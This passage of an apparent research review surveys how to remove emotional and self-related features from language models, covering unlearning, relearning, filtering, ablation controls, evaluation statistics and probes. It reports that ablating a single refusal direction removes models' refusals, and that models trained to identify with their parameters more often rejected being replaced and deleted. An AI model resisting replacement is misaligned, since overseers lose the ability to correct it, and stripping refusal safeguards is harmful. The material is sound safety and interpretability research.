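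A developer who removes fear from a model will want to keep closely related abilities, such as recognising danger. In several studies of unlearning where what was to be removed resembled what was to be kept, most of the methods tested performed poorly.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, 2025) used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from the language model Zephyr 7B. They tried two retain sets, one of general Wikipedia text and one from the same fields as the forget set. Both tests below are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would give 25%.

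| | Hazardous questions answered correctly | General knowledge questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 58.5% |
| RMU, general retain text | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| RMU, retain text from the same fields | 44.8% | 51.9% |
| Chen and colleagues' method, retain text from the same fields | 37.7% | 52.5% |

With similar retain text, RMU removed less of the hazardous knowledge and did more damage to general knowledge. Some of the extra damage may have occurred simply because the retain set no longer contained general text to protect that knowledge. The more selective method in the last row concentrates on the dimensions of activity that are most active on forget text relative to retain text. It did better than RMU with the similar retain text, but still left far more hazardous knowledge than RMU did with the general retain text.

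Average scores can hide this kind of damage. In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), an image classifier had to stop recognising aquarium fish as fish but continue to recognise four other kinds. One existing method reduced accuracy on aquarium fish from 90% to 1%. Accuracy fell only from 85% to 82% on unrelated images, but from 80% to 3% on the other fish. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends a separate test on the retained examples that most resemble the forgotten ones.

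Cheng and colleagues showed that the damage to the other fish was avoidable. They first made the classifier forget aquarium fish while protecting only its performance on unrelated images. They then retrained it on the other fish, removing from each update any part that would change its losses on the aquarium fish or the unrelated images. Afterwards, accuracy was 2% on aquarium fish and 78% on the other fish. They also tested the method on a text classifier that had learned to label toxic comments about LGBTQ people as normal. One existing method corrected most of these errors but lowered accuracy on harmless comments about the same group from 95% to 58%, while the new method lowered it only to 86%. The new method requires labelled examples of whatever needs protection. A developer could collect these for threat recognition, but collecting them for every ability that might depend on fear would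 be hard.

The unlearning method also affects which knowledge is lost. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) made four language models unlearn facts about Harry Potter and about US senators. They scored each question by how closely the people and things in it were connected to others in the source texts. Before unlearning, the models answered questions about well-connected facts more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. The correlations were weaker but still positive after training that overwrote the facts with generic continuations, and negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, after gradient ascent.

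Shah and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent repeatedly damages the parameters behind well-connected facts, because those facts share parameters with many others in the forget set. Emotions are connected to nearly everything that happens in a story. If the same pattern holds for them, overwriting would tend to leave them in place, while gradient ascent would badly damage them and whatever shares their parameters.

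### How easily the capacity comes back

If unlearning has removed an ability, the model should need as much training to regain it as a model that never had it would need to learn it. Shilov and colleagues tested this on models like Wybitul's. They trained the models on a mixture of biology and other articles until they matched an ordinary model at biology. The model that had undergone RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology, one trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without biology or its adjacent subjects needed 92 million. RMU had evidently left most of the knowledge in the network.

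The gap may be wider in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran a similar comparison for medical knowledge on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU regained it with one-thirteenth as many tokens as a model that had never seen the medical words. Resistance to relearning also declined faster with model size under RMU than when the data was withheld.

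Further training can also restore material removed by other methods, to different degrees. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation, a related method, quickly recovered the forgotten material when trained on the forget set again. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), after relearning on only a tenth of the forget set, a model unlearned with one version of negative preference optimisation stayed close to a model that had never seen the material. Comparisons can mislead if the methods start from different levels of forgetting, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) matches those levels first.

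*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearned models tend to recover the forgotten material even when they are later trained only on separate, harmless data. This would be a particular problem for emotions, because developers often adapt a finished model by training it on conversations, and ordinary conversations are full of feelings. A model that had unlearned fear might regain it during a routine update.

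### What a truly unlearned model would have to lose

So far, the loss of other abilities has counted as damage to avoid. Yoon, Jun and No argue in *Position* (2026) that under the original definition of unlearning, some of this loss is exactly what should happen. If $D$ is the training data and $F$ is the forget set, a method has unlearned $F$ only if the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without it:

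$$\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D), F) \approx \text{Train}(D \setminus F)$$

It follows that if a model trained without $F$ would lack an ability, the unlearned model must lack it too. In their example, a developer trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems without permission, and then has to make the model unlearn them. A model that refuses to repeat the solutions but is still better at mathematics because of them has not unlearned them. But if the model would have learned the same mathematics from other sources, unlearning should leave that ability intact.

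Yoon and colleagues don't classify most current methods as unlearning. Gradient ascent suppresses certain outputs, and RMU makes internal activity uninformative, but neither is designed to reproduce the model that would have existed without the data. They accept that retraining a large model for comparison is often too expensive, and say researchers should then use the best available substitute or describe their goal differently. They also accept that people may not want the retrained model, since it might invent answers to questions about the missing material. They consider it legitimate for a developer to want something better, but they don't call that goal unlearning.

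To apply this definition to emotion, a developer must decide which texts to include in $F$. Suppose they include only texts mainly about feelings, such as diaries, love poems and self-help books. The remaining novels, court reports and news stories would still describe frightened and grieving people, and a model trained on them would probably learn to represent those people's emotions. A perfectly unlearned model would then still represent fear. Something similar happened when Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues trained an image classifier on only 35,000 of their 40,000 training images. It still classified 86% of the other 5,000 correctly because it had learned the same categories from the images it was trained on.

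To remove the concept, the forget set $F$ would have to include nearly every text that expresses or implies a feeling. Deleting emotional words wouldn't be enough, since "She slammed the door and would not speak to him" conveys anger without naming it. $F$ would therefore include parts of most fiction, conversation, biography and journalism. A model also learns what people believe, want and plan from these texts. A model trained without them would probably be poor at theory of mind, so a perfectly unlearned model, which must match it, would be too.

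This is a serious objection to removing emotion by unlearning in the strict sense, but it doesn't show that theory of mind depends on emotional features. A story about a jealous husband contains information about jealousy, and also about false beliefs, marriage and English grammar. A model trained without the story lacks everything it would have learned from it, even if the network would have represented each subject separately. Withholding the text is therefore likely to remove more than deleting only the emotional features would.

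A developer who wants to delete emotional features but keep theory of mind wants an edit that no choice of training data would produce. Yoon and colleagues' argument does not rule out such an edit, and whether it is possible depends on whether the two abilities share computation. Existing unlearning methods often fail to undo behaviour that a model learned from deliberately corrupted training data, so if theory of mind survives one of these methods, the emotional features may have survived too.

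### Withholding a capacity during training

Developers can also prevent a model from acquiring an ability. The simplest way is *data filtering*, which removes the relevant text before training. Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering out medical knowledge. One deleted whole documents, and the other filtered individual tokens, so a mostly harmless document could stay.

Token filtering was much more effective than document filtering. The largest token-filtered model did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 30 times less. The token-filtered model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from medical exams was close to chance. Token filtering slightly worsened results in biology but did not measurably worsen them in other sciences or the humanities. Stricter filters, which removed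 more tokens, made the models worse at everything.

Filtering depends on accurate labels. One classifier for hazardous biology that Shilov and colleagues mention caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Selective gradient masking is less sensitive to labelling errors. After training, the developer sets the reserved part of the network to zero, which removes what that part learned. Even when some of the unwanted text is unlabelled, much of what the model learns from it still ends up in the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model on English and Spanish stories and trying to remove the Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, and the rest of the network learned only as much from them as an ordinary model learns from about one million.

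Masking also modestly reduces performance on general Wikipedia subjects, where the model without its biology part was as good as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computing power. It was as resistant to relearning biology as a model whose training data had excluded both biology and its adjacent subjects, and it kept more knowledge of those adjacent subjects.

Masking works best from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes adding it to a model that had already finished its main training. After the reserved part was deleted, the model still answered 68.4% of questions about the target correctly, because masking did not affect the knowledge already stored in the original parts. Most existing models would need retraining from scratch, or additional methods that move the old knowledge out of those parts.

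Masking would also be hard to use for emotion. The reserved part learns everything that the labelled texts teach, not only the property they were labelled for. Biology made up 3.7% of the data, so the rest of the network could still learn from nearly all of Wikipedia. If half of the training data counted as emotional, the rest of the network would learn only what leaked through from that half, and deleting the reserved part would delete much of what the model knew about people.

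The closest measured case is toxic language, which, like emotion, depends on tone and context. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. Models trained on more of it were better at recognising toxic text, and simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from their internal activity. A moderate share also improved models' general knowledge, but those models were trained on more text overall, which may explain some of the gain. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study by Longpre and others in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at answering questions on most subjects.

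Partial filtering can also make later removal harder. In a very small network with more features than dimensions, Li and colleagues found that a feature's direction overlapped more with others when the feature was rare in the training data. They suggest that the same happens to toxicity in filtered models. Consistent with this, the Olmo models trained on some toxic text were easier to steer away from toxic writing without harming their other abilities. If emotions behave the same way, a developer who filtered out most emotional text and then tried to delete what remained could do more damage than one who hadn't filtered at all.

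### Why facts may be the easier case

Most of these results concern bodies of knowledge, such as biology, medicine or the plot of a novel. Medical text contains many words that rarely appear elsewhere. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text, and could learn to refuse medical questions. They think the models did this by separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, because the models were worse at distinguishing neurology text from infectious disease text. They point out that toxic text consists mostly of ordinary words in a toxic context. The same is true of much emotional text, so a model couldn't rely on unfamiliar words to recognise it.

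Facts and emotions probably also differ in how the network uses them. Frog anatomy rarely helps a model continue a text about Roman history, but the model probably uses characters' feelings to predict their behaviour, as Sofroniew and colleagues argue. Removing a fact mostly affects questions about that fact and closely related ones, whereas removing fear could affect predictions in texts on any subject.

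For self-related features, the right forget set depends on which feature is being removed. An AI's statements about itself are easy to find. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a dataset used for general training, but is common in the data that developers later use to train assistants. A developer could delete such sentences from the later data and leave most human writing intact. This wouldn't work for introspection, which researchers can't recognise from the wording of a sentence.

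Training a model on simple statements about itself can change behaviour that the statements don't mention. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the model's "I" refers to. In one version it was the model's parameters, and in another the process currently running. The dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements. Yet models trained to identify with their parameters rejected a proposal to replace and delete those parameters 45 percentage points more often than before the training. Their willingness to accept other changes, such as changes to their goals, moved by no more than 12 points.

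Hao and Ho added a self-description instead of removing one, so their result is only indirect evidence about unlearning. It suggests that a model's self-description affects its decisions, so removing it could change what the model does as well as what it says about itself.

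## Measuring what was lost and whether the feature is gone

After editing a model, a researcher has to test which abilities declined and whether the feature is really gone. The two results have to be interpreted together, because an edit that fails to remove the feature will often preserve the abilities that depend on it.

### What to compare

Suppose a developer deletes a fear direction and the model then solves fewer reasoning problems. The drop could come from the loss of fear, from disturbing the network at all, or from chance. To tell these apart, the developer needs at least four versions of the model:

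- the intact model
- the model without the fear direction
- the model after a random cut of equal size
- the model without a related feature, such as sadness

The random cut can easily be too small. Deleting one random direction removes almost nothing from a wide stream, while the direction of a real feature can carry much more activity. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a fairer control for features from a sparse autoencoder. It adds random features to the cut one at a time until the vector they remove is about as long as the one the target features remove.

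Comparing a deletion with only one random deletion can also mislead. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), deleting a chosen set of attention heads from a small model lowered its score on one task by 80.5 percentage points. Compared with one random set of heads from the same layers, the chosen heads seemed to matter twice as much. But across ten random sets the average loss was 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1, so the true ratio was closer to 1.4.

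The random cut is a useful control only if it noticeably disturbs the model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a random cut changed the wording of 42 out of 50 answers but left the behaviour under study intact. Similarly, in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), switching off 26 features linked to self-correction made Llama 3.3 70B correct itself less often, while switching off random features with similar activity did not.

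Deleting a related feature serves as a control because random directions mostly miss the clusters where related features lie. If deleting sadness harms theory of mind as much as deleting fear does, the loss is not specific to fear.

Each version then takes the same tests. These need to cover the four abilities and whatever lies closest to the target, and each test needs a control that shares its format:

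| Ability | Possible test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Problems with several dependent steps and no emotional content | The same steps as separate questions |
| Theory of mind | Stories in which a character holds a false belief | Questions about what is true in the story |
| Planning | Tasks in which an early choice limits later ones | The same tasks with the plan supplied |
| Instruction-following | Requests with limits that a program can check, such as a word count | The same requests without the limits |
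| Abilities closest to fear | Recognising danger, or predicting what a frightened character will do | Nearly identical texts in which nothing is dangerous |

If a model fails both the false-belief questions and their controls, it has probably become worse at reading stories in general. The false-belief stories should also include some with little emotion, such as one where a character looks for keys that someone has moved. A model that fails only when the belief is about someone's feelings has lost something much closer to the features being removed than theory of mind as a whole.

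In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used many of these safeguards. They looked for a direction behind capitulation, which is when a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one because the user objects. They deleted it from Qwen2.5-7B and tested the model on questions they had not used to find it. Capitulation fell by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). As a negative control, they deleted a direction from a smaller model, where it had failed to predict capitulation, and found no clear effect.

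They also found that storing a model's numbers less precisely changed the outcome of about one conversation in ten, and that two programs running the same model often produced different answers. Comparing an intact model in one program with an edited model in another could therefore show a loss that the edit didn't cause.

### The best-measured case

Researchers have measured the cost of deleting a single direction most thoroughly for refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives scores for 13 open chat models before and after such a cut. The changes, in percentage points, were:

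| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many academic subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
| ARC | School science | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 |

Most changes outside TruthfulQA were indistinguishable from noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which declined on MMLU and WinoGrande. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. If the edit had no effect and the models were independent, all 13 scores would fall about once in 8,000 times. In a 2026 comparison, an edited version of a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, showed the same pattern,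 scoring 0.7 points lower on MMLU and 6.9 points lower on TruthfulQA.

The drop has several explanations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* suggests that TruthfulQA is close to the subject of refusal, since it asks about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The intact Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version called it "the eternal question" and offered possible reasons for the secrecy. On this account, declining a request and rejecting a false premise are partly the same ability, so some of the drop comes from losing what the edit was meant to remove.

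A second analysis from 2026 provides evidence against the alternative explanation that the model lost knowledge, at least for one Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could tell true statements from false ones 87.3% of the time before the cut and 86.7% afterwards. But the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model ranked the true answer above a false one fell from 49.9% to 46.3%. The model apparently still represented the truth about as well, but was more likely to endorse popular falsehoods. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, while two other models of similar size had no clear drop.

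The format of the test probably doesn't explain the drop. Many of the multiple-choice answers in TruthfulQA can be guessed from clues in the options alone, but that analysis used a version with one true and one false answer, which removes most of those clues, and the drop remained in the two affected models. Why only some models are affected is still unknown. The directions for refusal and truth may overlap more in some models, but this hasn't been tested.

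Removing a fear feature could have a similar result. The edited model might still represent a bridge as unsafe but be less likely to warn anyone about it. A test of danger recognition should therefore check both what a classifier can detect in the model's activity and what the model writes.

The refusal results are only weak evidence that removing fear features would do little damage to a model's other abilities. None of the benchmarks tests theory of mind, planning or instruction-following. Refusal is also a narrow behaviour, whereas a model probably uses emotional features whenever it predicts what people will do.

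### How a good average hides a loss

A benchmark average dilutes any loss that affects only a few questions. If 2% of the questions in a test depend on recognising fear, and accuracy on those falls from 80% to 40%, the average falls by only 0.8 points, which a reader would probably dismiss as noise.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on subtly harmful advice and found that some ways of testing them hid changes in behaviour. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not move, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. In the main experiments, letting the model reason before answering hid much of the change. When three quarters of the medical advice in training was harmful, Qwen3.5-9B gave acceptable answers to questions about its own self-interest only 1.2 points less often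 with reasoning, but 30.4 points less often without it. Kaplan changed the models by training rather than by deleting a feature, but testing with reasoning both on and off also makes sense for an edited model, since written reasoning might make up for a loss that shows when the model answers directly.

Researchers also judge an edit by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

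$$D = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $x$ and $q(x)$ is the edited model's. A small average value looks reassuring, but it can miss a real loss in two ways.

A researcher may miss damage by measuring it on the wrong text. Removing the refusal feature from Yi 34B raised its prediction loss on general web text by only 0.5%, from 1.862 to 1.872. On answers that the intact model had written to ordinary instructions, the loss rose by 36%, from 0.191 to 0.259.

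The divergence also doesn't measure whether the model's answer changed. If there are two possible answers and the probability of the right one falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the model now prefers the wrong answer, yet the divergence is only 0.02. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.85, the model still prefers the right answer, but the divergence is 0.12. An edit that changes many answers the model was unsure of can therefore have a lower divergence than one that changes no answers.

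### How many questions a test needs

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions that someone could have asked, so a score is only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the 95% interval around its score is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On a 500-question test, a score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 points either way. The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain, because both scores have sampling error. If the intact model scores 80% and the edited one 77%, and a researcher compares only the two totals, the interval around the three-point drop is 5.1 points either way. The researcher could accurately report "no significant change" even though the edited model may have lost several points.

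*evalci* (2026) similarly reports that a two-point gap in public rankings could often be due to chance, even with a few thousand questions. In one comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

A paired comparison is more precise because both models answer the same questions and the researcher looks only at the answers that changed. Suppose that 30 answers go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The drop is again three points, but the interval is now 2.6 points either way, which excludes zero. If 60 answers worsen and 45 improve, the drop is still three points, but the interval widens to 4.0 points either way, so the drop could again be due to chance. Researchers should therefore report the number of changed answers as well as the total.

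It is better to decide in advance how small a loss the test must detect. A common standard is to detect that loss 80% of the time, which requires it to be at least 2.8 standard errors. In the example with 45 changed answers, that means 3.7 points. Under the assumptions of an example in Miller's paper, detecting a loss of three points takes about 969 questions. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the loss, so detecting a loss of one point would take nine times as many, or about 8,700.

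These figures assume that the questions are independent. Theory-of-mind tests often ask several questions about one story, and a model that misunderstands the story may fail them all. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage was three times the one that assumes independence. A test with 500 questions about 50 stories may be little more informative than one with 50 independent questions.

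When a researcher finds no clear loss, Kaplan recommends reporting how large a loss could have gone undetected. This figure is the distance from zero to either end of the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% interval. If the measured change is −1 point with a standard error of 1.3, the interval runs from about −3.1 to +1.1, so the edit might have lowered the score by up to about three points. A developer can then decide whether a loss of that size would be acceptable.

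### Compensation by later layers

Removing part of a network can also seem to do little damage because the rest of the network compensates. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the original answer than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's score, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

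Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of *self-repair* in several model families when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. The repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token.

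Perhaps 30% of the effect came from the rescaling step before the final scores. This step brings the stream to a standard size, so if deleting a direction shortens the stream, rescaling enlarges everything that is left. Deletion by projection shortens the stream whenever the text activates the deleted direction, so some of this enlargement will happen in all those cases.

Newer work has identified many of the components responsible. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the task of naming who receives a gift. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for producing the right name. The intact model scores that name 2.57 points higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads changed this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.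 Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring how much damage each head's removal does in the intact model and again after the main heads are gone. Removing a backup does much more damage in the second case.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such components switch on in response to damage. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons account for more than half of the verdict. Many other directions push against those neurons even in the intact model. When the researchers weakened the main neurons step by step, the contribution of each other direction changed almost in a straight line:

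$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the main neurons no longer distinguish true from false. For example, a direction with an own contribution of 0.5 and a $\gamma$ of −1.5 contributes −1 in the intact model and +0.5 after the cut. The direction follows the same rule before and after the cut, although the change makes it look like a backup that has switched on. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights of this kind.

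Both effects may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the weakening of known suppressor heads from the increased contribution of all other components. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair. Some of that 0.51 could also follow the straight-line rule, so the split doesn't settle the dispute.

A developer who only wants to know how the edited model will perform can use the score measured after other components have compensated for the missing feature. But that score underestimates how much the intact model relied on the feature. If a model still does well on theory-of-mind tests after its fear feature is removed, the intact model may still have used that feature to predict behaviour, with other components able to take over. Removing those components as well could do far more damage than the first test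 suggests.

### Checking that the feature stays gone

McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers only compensate for the missing answer or also rebuild the missing features. A removal has failed if later layers rebuild the feature, but a network can also lose the feature and still reach the right answer by another route.

The simplest check is to record the stream after the cut, at every layer and token, and confirm that its projection onto the deleted direction is zero apart from rounding errors. This catches programming mistakes and layers that write the direction back. A behavioural check should accompany it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), the researchers deleted the direction of the correct answer's token on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly. The answer survived in only 17 cases, compared with 113 after a random cut. A working procedure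 should produce this result, but few conclusions would be safe without checking that it does.

A probe's failure to find a feature at one layer is little evidence that later layers lack it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes using LEACE to erase an object's spatial extent from the stream. A linear probe explained 90% of the variation in this property before the edit, and a newly trained probe explained almost none afterwards. One attention step later, a probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the intact model.

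The edit also made it harder to read a neighbouring property, redshift, which is related to an object's distance. That loss lasted longer than the loss of spatial extent, the edit's target. By the end of the encoder, a probe could explain 2.3 percentage points less of the variation in spatial extent than it could in the intact model, and 5.4 points less of the variation in redshift.

How well a network rebuilds a deleted feature depends on where the developer deletes it and how many directions are removed. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that deleting a direction for Chinese in the early or middle layers of a small Qwen model left the share of Chinese characters in its output close to the usual 89%. Deleting it at layer 24 reduced the share to 17.6%. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines a model that passes its activations through the same layers several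 times. Deleting one concept's direction during the second pass only left all 42 answers intact, because later passes restored the direction. Deleting ten directions left only 6 answers intact.

Removing a feature at one well-chosen layer may not remove it completely. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), removing a concept at the best single layer still left, on average, about a third of the original separation between texts with and without the concept, and that average covers only the more successful cases. The best layer was nearly always the deepest one tested, possibly because few layers remained to rebuild the concept before the researchers measured it. But earlier layers have already used the feature by that point, so a developer who wants it gone throughout the network has to remove it at every layer and check each one.

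### Searching for what remains

To check whether the feature is gone, researchers have to train a new probe on the edited network's activity and test it on new texts. A probe trained before the edit measures the deleted direction, so its signal disappears even if the network still represents the concept elsewhere.

A probe trained before an edit can miss a feature that the edit only weakened. If the edit multiplies the fear signal by 0.1, the old probe detects only a tenth of the original signal, but a new probe can recover all of it by using weights ten times as large. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) proves this for a class of edits that shrink parts of the activity without setting any to zero. In practice, noise and rounding limit how much a new probe recovers.

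Linear probes also miss anything stored in a nonlinear form, so researchers should try several kinds of probe. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests its erasure method with three additional types. On one dataset, a small neural network identified the erased concept in 52.9% of cases, close to the 50.1% expected from guessing. A method that labels each text by its nearest neighbours reached 57.3%, so testing with only the neural network would have made the erasure look more complete than it was.

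A concept can also remain detectable within groups of texts, as in the earlier example of fear and danger. On chest X-rays edited with LEACE, He and colleagues found no remaining information about chest tubes using two standard checks. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe still ranked a patient with a tube above one without it 77.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore tests within each task category separately and also uses a nonlinear probe.

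But successful recovery doesn't prove that the removal failed. A probe with enough training data can learn to infer fear from screaming, running and a dark forest, even in a model that has no feature for fear. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) reports recoverable information in image models of 83.3% with a linear probe and 86.7% with a small nonlinear one, even for models retrained from scratch, which are the usual reference for successful unlearning. The fairest comparison is therefore with a model that never learned the concept. No such model exists for emotion in large language models, so researchers have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether the feature still affects the edited model's behavior and how quickly further training restores it.

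A simple behavioural test can reuse the Tylenol example, in which the intact model's fear representation responded to a life-threatening dose even though the user sounded cheerful. If an edited model's reply still becomes more urgent as the dose rises, either some of the fear representation remains or the model recognises the danger in another way. Probes can help distinguish these two cases.

### When a removal costs nothing

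If test scores don't measurably drop after an attempt to remove a feature, the tested abilities may not have depended on it, or other components may have taken over its role. The test may also have had too few questions or the wrong ones. Or the removal may not have worked, because it targeted the wrong direction or later layers rebuilt the feature.

Aamir and Bin Adil's results show how easily a failed removal could be mistaken for a successful one. In Llama-3.1-8B, their capitulation direction narrowly passed the test for predicting the behaviour, scoring 0.71 against a threshold of 0.70, but deleting it had no clear effect on capitulation. A researcher who then measured only reasoning might have reported that the model could lose its tendency to capitulate without reasoning worse, although the tendency was still there.

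Researchers should therefore first measure the effect on the target. If an attempt to remove fear doesn't change how the model responds to frightening situations, an unchanged reasoning score provides no evidence about whether reasoning needs fear. A lower score would be only weak evidence, since the attempt may have damaged something else, as happened with redshift in the astronomy model.

Researchers can learn more by varying the strength of the cut and recording the remaining fear and each ability at every step. They can then compare two methods at the same level of removal, so that a weak method doesn't look safer because it removes less. If theory of mind declines steadily as fear disappears, but doesn't decline under random cuts of the same size, fear and theory of mind probably share something in the network. If theory of mind holds steady until fear is almost gone and then collapses,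 backups may have been covering the loss, or the stronger cuts may have pushed the network into states that never occurred in training. Removing the suspected backups while leaving fear intact would help distinguish these two explanations.

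## What happens when emotional features are changed or removed

How much deleting a model's fear would damage its other abilities depends largely on whether the model uses the same feature for other people's fear. The evidence suggests that models share features in this way for most emotions, though pain may be an exception.

### Whose emotion a feature represents

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, an emotion vector becomes active when the emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words, regardless of who feels it. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 passages in which two people feel different emotions. When a later sentence mentioned one of them again, activation of the vector for that person's emotion rose in the later layers, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model seems to retrieve each person's emotion when it is relevant.

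The model uses the same emotion vectors to read the user's message and to prepare the Assistant's reply, so deleting one would affect both. Sofroniew and colleagues tested the vectors on messages whose tone a good reply should not copy, such as a cheerful plan to drive all night without sleep. Readings at the end of the message barely correlated with readings just before the reply (0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better (a correlation of 0.87) than the readings on the user's message did (0.59).

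The pain direction behaves differently. Tagliabue and colleagues compared it with three others on their 420 short conversations. The table gives average readings in standard deviations:

| Direction | User mistreats the model | User describes their own suffering | Neutral conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
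| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

The pain reading rises when the user mistreats the model and falls below neutral when the user suffers. Conversations about a user's migraine or broken arm had the lowest pain reading of all 21 kinds, at −1.43. Fear and negative emotion are far above neutral in both situations, and somewhat higher when the user suffers, so deleting those features would affect how the model handles both.

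These figures suggest, but do not establish, that a developer could delete the pain feature without harming the model's response to other people's pain. The difference may partly reflect the subject matter, because the mistreatment consisted of insults, threats and rejection, while the suffering consisted of grief, illness and abuse. The direction may also track whoever speaks next, as the test with swapped roles suggested. In that case, deleting it would leave the model's response to a suffering user intact but affect the lines it writes for human characters.

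Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested sharing by changing models' internal activity instead of only measuring it. A model "visited" two meaningless places, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and wrote a few sentences about each. The researchers then had it process the text again, adding a valence vector only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. The text was the same every time, so any change in the choice must have come from the internal activity stored while reading. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it favour the other one.

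Berg and Kaiser then rewrote the text so that a woman called Maya visited the zones. Steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. When the model and Maya both visited the zones in one conversation, the model's own visits affected its choice somewhat more. They conclude that the valence mainly becomes a property of the zone, available to anyone choosing between zones. Removing valence from these models would therefore probably not remove something private to the model.

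### Strengthening, weakening and removal

Nearly all experiments on emotional features use steering, which differs from removal in what it leaves for later layers to read. Take the earlier example, in which the fear reading is 20 on calm text and 26 on frightened text:

| Change to the reading | Calm text | Frightened text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
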